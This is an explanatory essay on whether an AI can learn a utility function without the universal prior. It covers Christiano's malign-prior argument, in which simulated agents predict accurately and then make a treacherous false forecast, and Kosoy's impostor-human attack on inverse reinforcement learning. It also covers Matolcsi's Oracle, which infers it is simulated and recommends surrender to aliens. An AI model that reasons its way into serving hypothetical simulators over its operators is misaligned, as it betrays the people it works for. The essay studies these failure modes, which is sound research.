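# Can an AI recover a utility function from its observations without relying on the universal prior?

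## The universal prior and the claim that recovering a utility function needs it

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, or each possible history of the world, with higher numbers for the ones someone prefers. If a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent those preferences. An agent with a utility function and probabilities for the outcomes can choose between risky actions. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total.

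Much of the theory of artificial intelligence starts from this picture. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, Hutter (2009) says that most, if not all, known facets of intelligence amount to maximising some reward or utility function. He also says that, outside special cases, the designer does not know the utility function or the agent's environment in advance. Finding the utility function has since become a separate research problem. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) list specifying the right kind of objective as one of two major technical obstacles to AI alignment, the task of making an AI's behaviour serve its operators' interests. One response is value learning, in which an AI infers from data what people want, instead of designers writing it down by hand. Recovering a utility function is value learning that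 produces an explicit function the AI can then maximise.

Suppose a colleague takes tea from the office drinks machine on twenty mornings running. She may prefer tea, or she may prefer coffee and think that this machine makes it badly. Both explanations predict twenty cups of tea, so the record alone cannot distinguish them. An observer who concludes that she prefers tea is relying on a judgement made before looking, that a plain liking for tea is more common. A prior expresses such judgements as starting weights. If the weights are 0.9 for "prefers tea" and 0.1 for "prefers coffee, distrusts the machine", the twenty cups leave them unchanged. Suppose she then orders coffee in a good café, and the first explanation gave that order a probability of 5% and the second 95%. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the matching probability and rescales, which raises the second explanation from 10%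 to about 68%.

So data can overturn a prior, but only among the explanations the observer considers, which are called the hypothesis class. If the colleague drinks tea to keep a friend company and the observer did not include that explanation, it starts with no weight, and no number of further observations will give it any.

### Definition and properties of the universal prior

At the drinks machine common sense supplies both the list of explanations and their weights. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior for cases where common sense supplies neither. His proposal, known as the universal prior or the Solomonoff prior, takes as its hypotheses all the programs for a universal computer, a machine that can imitate any other computer once it has a suitable translating program. Each program gets a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. Xu (2020), in *The Solomonoff Prior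 is Malign*, describes the purpose as answering the question "what is the probability of X?" for any finite string of symbols X. Observations enter as such strings, since a camera recording or a log of someone's purchases is in the end a sequence of zeros and ones. In symbols, the prior probability of a string x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Hutter gives an equivalent reading: feed the machine a random program by flipping a fair coin for each bit, and M(x) is the chance that the output starts with x. Ten flips produce one particular 10-bit program with probability 1/1,024, and thirteen flips produce one particular 13-bit program with probability 1/8,192. The 10-bit program therefore outweighs the 13-bit program eight to one, and every further bit halves a program's weight again.

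In Hutter's account, the universal prior combines two old maxims. Epicurus said to keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence, and Occam's razor says to favour the simplest. The prior therefore includes every program but gives more weight to short ones. It measures simplicity by description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, K(x), which is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces x. A string of a million ones has a short description, while a typical random string has none shorter than a listing of its digits. Short programs dominate the sum, so M(x) is roughly 2^(−K(x)).

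The weights of infinitely many programs can have a finite sum because they fall off fast enough. The sum counts only minimal programs, those that have read just enough input to print x, so no program in it is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the weights of any set of binary strings with that property add up to at most 1. Bédard (2025) proves this in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* and gives the example of the strings 0, 10, 110 and 111, whose weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 sum to 1.

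The predicted probability that a given bit follows x is M(x followed by that bit) divided by M(x). As an artificial example, suppose only two programs still match everything seen so far, one of 10 bits that will print a 1 next and one of 13 bits that will print a 0. The prediction is then 8/9 for a 1 and 1/9 for a 0. If a 0 appears, the 10-bit program is ruled out and the 13-bit program has all the remaining weight. The scheme can also handle chance in the world, because M is also a weighted average over computable probability distributions, each weighted by its description length in the same way.

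The case for the prior rests mainly on a bound on its total prediction error. The proof is short for a sequence without randomness. Suppose that some program of L bits prints the true sequence. That program always stays in the sum, so M(x) never falls below 2^(−L), however long x becomes. M(x) is also at most the product of the probabilities that M assigned to each bit in turn. Whenever M favoured the wrong bit, it assigned the right one a probability of at most one half, so each mistake at least halves the product. M can therefore make at most L mistakes. For example, a predictor built on M makes at most 1,000 mistakes in a world with a 1,000-bit description, even if that world runs for ever. Solomonoff's theorem of 1978 also covers random sequences. If a computable distribution μ generates the bits, the squared gaps between M's probability for the next bit and the true probability have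 an expected sum, over all time, of at most (ln 2)/2 times K(μ), or about 0.35 K(μ). Because this sum is finite over infinitely many predictions, the gap shrinks towards zero.

This guarantee is about predicting observations. If two programs print the same observations forever, the bound does not favour either one. The hypotheses that the colleague likes tea and that she distrusts the machine may predict the same observations for as long as she stays in the office. A later theorem on inferring preferences from behaviour shows that a bias towards simple explanations does not by itself identify what a person wants.

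No program can compute M exactly. That would require determining, for every program, whether it will ever print x, and some programs run indefinitely without any sign of whether they will. One can approach M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding each one's weight when it prints x, but one can never tell from the running total how much further it will rise. Practical methods therefore substitute something computable for the description length. Hutter mentions Lempel-Ziv file compression and the statistical method of minimum description length. A comment under Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) sketches a version closer to the original: give equal weight to all programs of one fixed length and stop each after a set running time. Equal weights still favour short programs here, because a 10-bit program followed by arbitrary filler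 makes up 1 in every 1,024 strings of the fixed length. According to the commenter, this finite version keeps a similar bound on errors relative to any predictor that is both short and fast. The universal prior therefore remains relevant to discussions of real systems, though any real system contains at most a computable variant of it.

### Dependence on the reference machine

A program's length is defined only relative to a particular computer, called the reference machine, and the choice of machine changes the weights. Sunehag and Hutter illustrate this in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) with a box that holds a carrot, an apple or an orange. One code uses its first bit for "vegetable or fruit" and, for fruit, a second bit for "apple or orange". The carrot then has a one-bit code and a weight of 1/2, while the apple and the orange have two-bit codes and weights of 1/4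 each. Another code has three symbols, one per object, and gives each object a weight of 1/3, though neither code reflects any knowledge about the box.

The choice of universal machine can do only limited harm to prediction. Any universal machine can imitate any other by running a translating program, so changing the machine adds at most the length of that program to a description. This result is called the invariance theorem. If the translating program is 100 bits long, the weight of a single hypothesis may change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, but the bound on prediction errors grows by only 100. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) lists dependence on the machine and uncomputability as two well-known problems with the Solomonoff prior. It notes the usual reply to the first, that different Solomonoff priors converge as data accumulate.

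An agent that acts has no such protection. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, study AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, which puts a universal prior on its environment and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. They show why no invariance theorem can exist for AIXI. For any computable policy π (a rule that fixes the action after each history), they construct a prior that gives weight 1/2 to one special environment. That environment behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments as long as the agent follows π, and gives zero reward forever after the agent first departs from π. The prior is still universal because it also gives the ordinary mixture weight ε/2, for some small positive number ε, so every computable environment has some weight.

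While the agent obeys π, both parts of this prior predict the same observations, so no observation shifts the odds between them. With rewards between 0 and 1, the expected value of departing from π is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. If ε is 0.01, the agent keeps to π whenever it expects more than a hundredth of the maximum reward from doing so. Leike and Hutter call this the dogmatic prior because π can be any ideology. They also construct an "indifference prior", under which an agent with a finite lifetime finds all actions equally good. They concede that the machine behind the indifference prior is unnatural, since its shortest program is longer than the agent's lifetime, but nobody has a definition of a natural machine that would rule out such cases. They also mention extra exploration as a remedy for bad priors in general.

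Both results bear on value learning. An AI that only observes a stream of data is like the predictor, whose starting bias fades. But an AI that must choose what to ask people, or what to try in front of them, is more like AIXI, and the bias of its prior may persist because the AI never makes the observation that would correct it.

### The claim of 2016

*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* recounts a 2016 blog post in which Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the universal prior may be "malign" because agents inside some of the hypotheses might steer the predictions to their own ends. The claim that recovering a utility function needs the universal prior comes from a thread about this argument on an alignment research forum, under the heading "The universal prior is malign". The exchange appears to have been between Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, a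 researcher in the mathematical theory of alignment.

The opening comment, apparently Kosoy's, argued that the problem was worse than Christiano thought. He had treated it as a danger for exotic designs that use the universal prior explicitly. She replied that any realistic AI has to model an environment far more complex than itself. It cannot run such a model in full, so it has to reason about the environment abstractly, and it will make much the same predictions as a system that reasons about the universal prior. She concluded that an AI with good reason to think a powerful agent is simulating it should take that possibility seriously, whatever its design.

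Her example was an AI that learns by inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from an agent's observed behaviour. A reward function gives a score to each situation or action. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that earns a high score, whereas IRL assumes that the person observed chooses more or less well by their own standards and looks for reward functions under which their actions would make sense. A Bayesian version weights each candidate reward function by its prior weight times the probability that a person with that reward function would have acted as observed. The example of the colleague at the drinks machine is a small IRL problem, and it shows that the inferred reward function depends as much on the assumed link between wants and actions as on the actions. In Kosoy's example, the simulating agent persuades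 the AI that what looks like a human is an impostor with quite different values.

The exchange also covered a possible defence, updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent chooses the policy that is best by its prior, counting every place where the policy is carried out, rather than considering only the situation it observes. The standard illustration is counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100; on heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would have paid on tails. Someone who has already seen tails gains nothing by paying. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying is worth half of $10,000 minus half of $100, or $4,950, and refusing is worth nothing, so a UDT agent pays. Interviewed on the podcast AXRP (2021), Kosoy described UDT as a theory invented for problems of this sort and never fully formalised. A UDT agent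 that may be in a simulation considers all its copies together. The copies outside any simulation affect far more of the world, so the best policy is to act as though outside, even if most copies are inside. Comparing these effects requires a utility function, and Kosoy objected that an AI still trying to discover its utility function does not yet have one to use.

Christiano, who apparently wrote the reply, accepted the objection that UDT "fixes some possible problems" but maintained that "something like the universal prior" still "plays a role" in all the proposals for finding a utility function that are "credible". He made this claim in one sentence of a forum comment, without proving it or listing the proposals he had in mind.

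The claim's wording is also open to dispute. "Something like" leaves unclear how similar the prior must be, and "plays a role" would cover a proposal that uses such a prior for one minor component. "Credible" makes the claim harder to refute, because a defender can dismiss a counterexample as not credible. Another participant in the thread asked whether every process for discovering a utility function must use the unfiltered universal prior, or whether the AI could simply discount hypotheses on which it is in a simulation. The reply was that such a filter is hard to specify. This is weaker than the original claim, because a filter that is hard to specify may still be possible.

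### A reconstruction of the argument

The thread contains no derivation, so the reasoning below is a reconstruction that would make the sentence plausible. The sentence's author might have defended it differently.

1. An AI that infers a utility function from data needs a prior, because more than one utility function always fits the data.
2. The data come from a person in a physical world, and the designer knows neither the physics nor the person in full.
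3. The designer therefore cannot write out a list of hypotheses that is sure to contain the true one.
4. A list of every computable hypothesis does contain the true one, if the truth is computable.
5. Such a list is infinite, so its members cannot all have equal weight.
6. Description length is the best-defended general way to set the weights.

The drinks machine is enough evidence that a proposal needs some prior, but the claim is about a universal one. A designer who writes down three candidate utility functions and gives each a weight of 1/3 has supplied a prior. This prior contains no programs, ignores length, and has nothing in common with M except that its weights sum to 1. If "something like the universal prior" covered this case too, the claim would be true but would have no implications for simulated agents. The claim has content only if the later steps hold.

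The assumption most open to challenge is the unstated one that the true hypothesis has to be on the list. It has some support, since the error bounds above hold only when the true hypothesis is on the list, and Kosoy makes the same point about Bayesian guarantees in general in episode 14 of AXRP (2022). But a method can work without a guarantee. Engineers build bridges with models of steel that are false in detail. A rough model of a person may likewise be good enough for ordering their groceries, but it may not be good enough for an AI that will act on the resulting utility function with great power and little correction. People who think that small errors in a utility function become disastrous under strong optimisation therefore have more reason to want the truth on the list than people who expect humans to keep correcting the AI.

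One can also deny that the truth is computable, at least in a useful form. Physics might not be computable, and a person's values might not amount to a definite function. Even in a computable world, the AI is a small part of what it has to model, so it can never run the true hypothesis. Kosoy's opening comment contains an answer to this last difficulty, which is that an AI that reasons abstractly will reach similar conclusions anyway. But the claim then becomes a prediction about how a capable reasoner would behave, and no longer concerns a prior that the designer writes into the proposal.

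The weights on an infinite list of programs must be unequal, because they can have a finite sum only if they tend to zero along the list. There are only finitely many programs of any given length, so every prior over all programs, however its designer chose it, gives very small weights to programs that are long enough. This supports the argument, though the weights need not be 2 to the minus length. Leike and Hutter use "universal prior" for any assignment that gives every computable environment a positive weight with a total of at most 1, which is broader than Solomonoff's formula.

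There are two arguments for using description length in particular. The first is Sunehag and Hutter's derivation of Solomonoff's method from four requirements on an agent's behaviour. The agent must predict by choosing a program; its choices must respond consistently to what is at stake; before any data arrive, its choice between programs may depend only on their length and the stakes; and it may not switch programs after an observation that its program correctly predicted. The second argument is universality. The weights from a universal machine are never smaller than those from any other computable code by more than a constant factor, so using description length when another code would have been better loses only a bounded amount of predictive accuracy. Both arguments depend on the choice of reference machine, because the requirement that only length may matter takes one for granted and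 the constant factor can be enormous. A critic may also want to penalise programs for something besides length, such as running time, partly to reduce the weight of programs that simulate whole civilisations.

The reconstructed argument leads to something close to the universal prior if the designer wants a guarantee but knows almost nothing about the world or the person. A designer who doesn't need the guarantee, or who has knowledge to build in, need not accept the third step. Christiano's word "all" therefore needs checking against the actual proposals.

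### Three questions to ask of a proposal

A prior may cover the world, the person or the utility function, and a proposal may treat each of these differently. AIXI has a universal prior over environments but none over utility functions, because it receives its reward with each observation. In a simple IRL system, by contrast, the designer fixes the model of the world and of the person's decision-making, and the prior covers only reward functions. Saying that a proposal "uses the universal prior" is therefore incomplete without specifying what that prior covers.

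*Does the class contain all programs, weighted by length?* A proposal may meet only one of these two conditions. A long list of utility functions weighted by the simplicity of their formulas meets the second but does not include all programs. A prior over all programs that penalizes running time meets only the first, because its weights depend on more than length. The finite version, with a fixed program length and a time limit, nearly meets both, and it would be pedantic to exclude it because it is computable. A practical test is whether an explanation the designer never considered, such as the colleague's wish to keep a friend company, starts with any weight.

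Simulated agents could change the result even if recovering a utility function does not require a prior that weights programs by length. Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, contends that the malignity argument depends little on Solomonoff induction and that a more general argument can replace it. This agrees with Kosoy's comment about realistic designs. An AI might choose among five utility functions that its designer wrote by hand and still rely on a separate, very capable predictor to work out what a person on camera is doing. If that predictor takes seriously the possibility that the camera feed comes from a simulation, whoever runs the simulation can influence which of the five the AI selects.

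## How simulated agents could corrupt the recovered utility function

Christiano's 2016 argument is about prediction rather than learning values. In his scenario, people record a camera's output as a string of bits and condition the universal prior on that string, discarding every program whose output disagrees with it. They then rely on the remaining programs for a high-stakes decision. Christiano thinks that most of the remaining weight may belong to programs that contain agents with plans of their own. He calls these agents "consequentialists", meaning only that they have preferences and act on them.

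### Christiano's argument step by step

A program that predicts the camera's output by modeling the real universe needs more than the laws of physics. It must also locate the camera and describe how the light falling on it becomes bits. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu considers a similar task, predicting what a certain person will type next. A program could simulate the person and the room, the whole Earth, the universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants simulate ours. Simulating the universe probably takes a shorter program than simulating the Earth, because the universe may have started in a simple state. It takes vastly longer to run, but running time does not affect a program's weight. However, the program still needs a long instruction to find one keyboard in the universe.

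Other universes matter here because very short programs can generate rich worlds. The usual example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. Christiano expects that in some of these worlds life will evolve, become intelligent and gradually spread. The program also needs an output channel, which is a rule that turns the world into a string, such as "print the state of this cell every thousand steps".

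If the inhabitants discover that their physics is simple, they can infer that a program containing them has substantial weight in the universal prior, and that they can therefore influence anyone who uses the prior. Whoever controls the cell that the program prints also controls its predictions. The inhabitants do not know which output channel applies to them, but they can list the simplest candidates and write the same message on many at once. Few of them need to care about the project. If a civilisation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attempting it, the manipulation loses only about 10 bits of weight in the prior.

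The simulated agents must first predict well, since a program drops out of the sum as soon as it prints a wrong bit. So they search other universes for places where someone is using the prior to make an important decision, choose among them by how much they would gain, and write out the observations made there. Their message agrees with the camera's recording for a long time. When a decision they care about arrives, they write a false forecast that leads the people with the camera to choose what the agents want. Christiano calls this the treacherous turn. The program loses its weight when the true bit arrives, but by then the people have acted.

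The bound on prediction errors limits how many mistakes a predictor makes but not when it makes them, so a predictor that fails once, at the worst moment, easily satisfies it. In a discussion under Xu's essay, one participant, apparently Christiano, said that malign agents could deviate only on important decisions where the user gets no feedback. He thought the malignity of the prior was unimportant where users can check the answer and recover from an error.

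One commenter objected in 2018 that a program which predicts correctly and later deceives must be longer than one which just keeps predicting correctly, and so must have less weight. Christiano answered that the program's only instructions are "run this cellular automaton and print this cell", and the deception follows from what the agents inside decide to do. He added that simulating the universe involves simulating the Earth in 1997, but a program for the universe need not be longer than a program for the Earth in 1997. The commenter withdrew the objection.

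### Estimates of the weights

A program that models the real world directly needs bits to specify the laws of physics, the camera's location and the encoding of its data. The simulators' program must instead specify a different physics, an output channel and which data stream to target. The simulators can choose a target using fewer bits because they can ignore every stream that nobody uses for an important decision, an advantage Christiano calls the anthropic update. Nobody has good estimates of the bit counts needed to tell whether this advantage makes the simulators' program the shorter one.

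Xu (2020) estimated how short a program for a universe with agents could be. People who compete to write short programs have written the Game of Life in 6, 32, 39 or 96 bytes, depending on the language. Xu uses the smallest figure because the simulators can concentrate on users whose reference machine gives the simulators' universe a short program. He adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern on an eight-by-eight grid and 2 bytes for the output channel, for a total of 16, then widens this to a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with agents. He compares this with at least a megabyte of data that a user would condition on, which is enough to show that someone is making an important decision with a particular version of the prior. He supposes that the simulators would care about only one universe in a million to one in a billion, and about perhaps one decision in 1,000.

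These are guesses, as Xu acknowledges. He bases the claim that 64 cells can start intelligent life on a 10-cell pattern that grows forever in the Game of Life and a 12-cell pattern that copies itself in a related game. The advantage from the simulators' focus also looks smaller in bits. A factor of a million is 20 bits, a factor of a billion is 30, and the selection of decisions adds another 10, so the total is 30 to 40 bits, or about 4 to 5 bytes. That would not offset the 10 bytes needed to specify a universe. The argument survives because the honest program must also specify a universe, as well as a long pointer to the camera. The megabyte is less decisive than it sounds, since a short program can print a megabyte of data, and this helps the honest program as much as the simulators.

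Charlie Steiner made a similar comparison in 2022, expecting to find the prior harmless. Eighty years of sensory input at 10 million bits a second comes to about 10¹⁶ bits. Writing down the state of the Earth's roughly 10⁵¹ electrons would take far more, so a program that models the real observer has to generate a whole universe, which might need only a few hundred bits, and then point to the observer. Steiner found that the result depends mostly on the length of this pointer compared with the one the simulators need. If one person in the universe uses the universal prior once, the simulators can single that person out with a short pointer, and they win. If every comparable observer uses it, the two pointers are equally long and the user is probably safe. But the first person to use it for a crucial decision is again easy to single out.

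Much of the dispute concerns the output channel. In 2018 the forum user X4vier, who described their own arguments as weak, argued that the simplest channel in a cellular automaton would probably start at the first step, long before any life evolved to control it. Christiano replied that the honest program could not use that channel either, because cameras also appear late and in odd places. X4vier accepted this.

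A critic made a stronger version of this point in about 2021. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a program, writes its output on a tape that it never reads again. Nothing inside the simulated world depends on that tape, so the inhabitants can't learn anything about it by experiment. If the machine has 80 output instructions, each of which might be "write 0", "write 1" or "do nothing", there are 3⁸⁰ possibilities. The inhabitants therefore lack about 127 bits of information, which they can't recover however intelligent they are. Christiano answered that they only need more of the possible output rules to read from something they control than from the camera. In his example, which uses invented figures, a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all output rules read from the camera and 2⁻⁶⁰⁰ read from the most energetic events in the universe. A civilisation that controls those events is then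 ahead by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰, though it will never find out whether its message arrived.

The critic also proposed a rival program without agents, which would directly compute which streams of data people use for important decisions and predict from those. It would have the simulators' focus but would never turn treacherous. By the critic's own estimates, the agents need 18 bits to emerge, 18 for the output not to start before they are ready, 40 for good guesses about the channel, 15 for the decision to imitate other people's data and 5 for the treacherous turn. The total is 96 bits, against 30 for the direct program, which would therefore outweigh the agents by a factor of 2⁶⁶. Christiano thought 30 was far too low, because describing a prior in its own language usually takes more bits than describing a simple universe. Both sides were relying on intuition. The critic's range for guessing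 the channel alone ran from 18 to 150 bits, and an error of 10 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand.

The most recent substantial contribution is Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), which partly accepts an argument he had previously rejected. He changed his mind because Solomonoff induction does not assume that anything in the universe is doing the predicting. The observations could come from the inside of a star, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a sensor attached to something that reasons. Simulators are interested only in decision makers, so a program that predicts through them can leave out most of those bits.

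Wyeth calls the user's universe Predictoria and the simulators' universe Adversaria. He quotes Wei Dai, who gives both the same laws of physics, so that their programs differ only in starting conditions and pointers. If Adversaria makes a trillion copies of Predictoria and each has roughly the weight of the original, the copies outweigh it a trillion to one. Wyeth replies that each such hypothesis also has to specify when the simulators intervene. Few moments have short descriptions, so interventions must become rare, and Predictoria should eventually learn that it is not in such a simulation. But this could take many years, and the important moments are the ones with short descriptions. He also thinks Adversaria must meet many conditions. It must have simple physics, evolve intelligent life fairly early, care a great deal about other universes, have computing power to spare and perhaps reach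 an agreement with rival simulators. He finds no obvious logical flaw in the argument but guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index page last edited in February 2026, lists no later post on the subject.

### Mu and the mumans

Kosoy calls the simulator in her IRL example Mu. The impostor is a "muman", a creature that passes for human but has Mu's values. An AI that believes it is watching a muman will infer Mu's values.

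Observation may not help the AI tell a human from a muman. Suppose it watches the colleague at the drinks machine and gives 1% to the hypothesis that she is a human who likes tea and 99% to the hypothesis that she is a muman imitating one. Both hypotheses predict that she will choose tea in the mornings. If Mu copies human behaviour exactly, they also make the same predictions about what she orders in a café, so each observation scales both weights equally and the AI stays at 99%. Inferred values are more vulnerable than predictions in this respect, because a camera's actual output eventually contradicts a false forecast about it, whereas Mu can make the muman behave like a human indefinitely and still benefit when the AI acts on the values it has inferred.

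The attack requires an AI that treats behaviour as possible pretence. A simple IRL system does not, so it would attribute human values to a perfect imitation of a human. Against such a system, Mu would have to work through predictions. Someone's behaviour at a drinks machine is little evidence of what she would do with control of a country, and an AI that fills this gap with a general predictor faces the problem of the camera again.

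### What updateless decision theory can and cannot repair

An agent that already knows its utility function has a good answer to Mu. Suppose it puts 99% of its weight on being simulated, with 1 unit of utility at stake, and 1% on being outside, with 1,000,000 units at stake because its choice affects a real planet. Choosing well for the simulation is worth 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 units, and choosing well for the outside is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000, so the agent should behave as though it were outside. UDT recommends this, but Kosoy added that UDT isn't required, because an ordinary expected utility maximiser reaches the same conclusion whenever its choice matters much less inside the simulation.

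Stakes a million times higher offset odds of at most a million to one, or about 20 bits. If the simulators had anything like the lead of 2⁴⁰⁰ in Christiano's illustration, the same calculation would favour Mu. The discussion under Xu's essay raised another defence available to UDT. The simulators' lead comes from the bits needed to specify one particular stream of observations. An agent whose utility function is about the universe at large can weight whole universes and consider what its policy does in each, without first locating itself. The participant who made this point, again apparently Christiano, said that malign hypotheses dominate the predictions of an agent's experiences but not its estimates of what it values. He added that something like the universal prior remains in the definition of utility, and that the attack returns if the designer defines utility by applying Solomonoff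 induction to the AI's experiences, for example by having it learn from a human. This position is close to the 2016 claim, but it includes a reason.

The AI in the muman example is in that position. The stakes of 1 and 1,000,000 come from a utility function on which a real planet matters far more than a short simulation, and the AI does not yet know whether that function is the right one. Under the hypothesis with 99% of the weight, the right values are Mu's, and Mu would not have built the simulation if it did not care about the planet outside. Suppose that handing the planet over is worth 1,000,000 by Mu's values and keeping it is worth 1,000,000 by human ones. If the AI considers all its copies together and averages the two functions by their weights, handing the planet over is worth 990,000 and keeping it is worth 10,000, so the same reasoning that protected the first agent leads this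 one to give the planet away.

Averaging may be the wrong procedure. The scale of a utility function is arbitrary, since the numbers 30, 20 and 10 represent a preference for tea over coffee and coffee over water just as well as 3, 2 and 1 do. Dividing Mu's function by 1,000 would leave Mu's preferences unchanged but reduce 990,000 to 990, which is less than the humans' 10,000. Averaging therefore requires a relative scale for the two functions, which UDT does not provide.

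*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* discusses a related difficulty with weighting hypotheses by their importance. Such weights would favour worlds where the AI's choice has large consequences, but the designer would have to get the measure of importance right before the AI could do any induction. The essay is pessimistic about this and reports that Christiano was too.

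### Ignoring the simulation hypothesis

The participant in the 2016 thread who suggested discounting simulation hypotheses had a reason to think this was safe. Mu can tamper only with the AIs it simulates. If every AI learns values as though it were outside a simulation, the AIs in Mu's simulation will recover Mu's values, but this does no harm because they control nothing outside it. The real AI will recover human values, because Mu can influence it only if it takes Mu into account, and it never does.

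The participant wondered whether uncertainty about values might spoil this, since an unsure AI could not rule out that it really cares about the simulators. The reply addressed only the difficulty of specifying the filter, and the participant accepted it. Hypotheses in the universal prior are programs, and they aren't labeled as simulations. Given a program that generates a universe, a filter would have to trace the process in it that produces the AI's observations and distinguish a camera in a room from a machine that imitates one. A broad rule would also exclude some true hypotheses, because developers do test AIs in artificial environments. A narrow rule against computer simulations would miss the scenario that Wyeth quotes from Wei Dai, in which the simulators build a physical copy of the planet and hide tiny robots in it that can interfere at crucial moments.

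The lack of a formal definition is a serious problem for a design that must be specified mathematically, but perhaps a smaller one for an AI that reasons loosely, as people do. In a later discussion, one commenter expected that an AI developed from a language model could use ordinary judgement to disregard universes with malign simulators, as humans can, if it had a good decision theory.

One commenter on Wyeth's post based a version of the proposal on Mu's incentives. Simulations use Mu's resources, so it will run them only if it expects to influence somebody. Mu therefore has no reason to simulate an agent that would never act on the simulation hypothesis, which makes the hypothesis improbable for that agent. Another commenter replied that an agent needs a model of its situation before it can apply any decision theory, and that the model comes from the prior. An agent with a corrupted prior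 would predict terrible consequences for most of its options without recognising an attack, and it would have no second set of beliefs by which to discount those predictions. The first commenter's answer relied on logical counterfactuals, which are statements about what would follow if the agent's own reasoning came out differently, but the commenter conceded that nobody has formalised them.

### Whether the simulators could work out what to do

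All of this assumes that Mu can find the users of the universal prior and predict them. In 2024 the forum writer nostalgebraist doubted that it could. No program can compute the universal prior, so agents inside a program can neither use it nor simulate anyone who does. They would have to study people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, because users do not want to wait while a program simulates galaxies irrelevant to their forecast. The agents' own program is slow because it does this, so it would have little weight in the substitute. On this view the agents cannot influence the faster priors they can reason about, and they cannot reason about the universal prior well enough to exploit their influence over it. Timing is also a problem, because a user who runs every program also runs the agents' own. A full simulation of that user therefore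 contains the agents again, one level down and slower, and they would see the moment for their intervention only after it had passed.

A defender of the argument replied that prediction does not require a full simulation, just as one of ten experts advising a government can guess, without building a copy of the government, which signs of competence the officials will trust. Nostalgebraist answered that some approximations change the outcome entirely, however small the error, and that this is probably one of them. The defender thought it probably was not, since a chess program can treat moves far ahead very crudely and still play well. Another commenter called the objection basically correct but blamed the thought experiment, which leaves unexplained how anyone got access to an uncomputable prior. Xu acknowledges that what the simulators give up also matters, since computing power used on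 strangers' decisions is not available for other things they enjoy.

Steiner thinks these limits make a malign prior "not a big deal". Nobody has a machine that computes the prior, and practical approximations give no weight to worlds they cannot simulate. An AI might still reason about simulators in the abstract, but he thinks it would struggle to work out what they want without running their universe. In the discussion under Xu's essay, Christiano also thought the problem was unlikely to matter much in realistic cases, because a predictor that finds and runs a hypothesis much smarter than itself is using its resources poorly. Kosoy disputed the premise, replying that the predictor need not run the attacker if it can infer what the attacker would do.

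Matolcsi's simpler argument relies on this kind of inference. He imagines a superintelligent Oracle, a system that only answers questions, which must predict whether humanity's President will later approve of going to war with neighbouring aliens or of surrendering to their demands. War is the better choice by ordinary reasoning, but the Oracle reasons that simulations of a lone Oracle at a turning point take few resources to run, so it is probably in one, and that the simulators will show it an approving President only if it recommends what they want. It judges the aliens' values to be more common among civilisations than human values, so it recommends surrender. The essay uses the universal prior only in its last part, where it compares simulations and real worlds in an infinite universe by description length.

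Matolcsi thinks the humans asked for a probability when they needed an expected value, which would have given most weight to the case where the aliens and the territory are real. For an Oracle whose owners know what they want, this is the same repair as in the previous example. But an AI that is still learning what its owners want has no expected values to report. Matolcsi doubts that any of this matters in the real world, at least in the intermediate term, and says there are more ordinary reasons to distrust an Oracle's advice.

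An AI would be partly protected if it didn't know what the simulators wanted, or if the simulators disagreed. If a thousand simulators wanted different things, their influence might cancel out. Xu replies that one simple universe may dominate any given decision, and that equally influential simulators could take turns, for example by each acting with a probability of 1% if there are a hundred of them. Matolcsi finds an aim that they would all share. They would like humans to hand power to an AI that estimates the values of the likely simulators as well as it can and then serves them. An AI could infer this aim without simulating any aliens.

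## Defining a person's judgement mathematically from recorded data

Four years before he made the claim, Christiano published a proposal that fits it closely. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines a utility function mathematically in terms of what one recorded person would conclude after long reflection. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under ideal conditions, instead of stating them directly (EA Forum, *Indirect normativity*). Christiano did not consider his version an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI, but he thought it was the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences. In a short LessWrong post introducing the proposal, *Formalizing Value Extrapolation*,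 he conceded that nobody would want to run an AI with these values but argued that critics could now state their objections concretely.

### The recorded person and the unlimited computer

The definition combines two mathematical objects, H and T. H describes how a particular person responds to whatever she sees and hears. T is an idealised computer with unlimited speed and memory. Researchers record the person's brain with neuroimaging and define H by an exhaustive search for a model that explains the recording. In a later comment, *What is paul-boxing?*, Christiano calls the result "the simplest model consistent with the observed input/output behavior". The definition then has H operate T through a terminal. She thinks for as long as she needs and enters a number, which is the utility U.

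Nobody has to build either object. Christiano says that the mathematical definition of a Turing machine with an input tape would do for T, and so would a formal specification of Python running with unlimited memory. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares U to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which can be defined in one line but which nobody could find by counting. Mathematicians can still estimate that number closely, and the hope is that an AI could estimate U in the same way.

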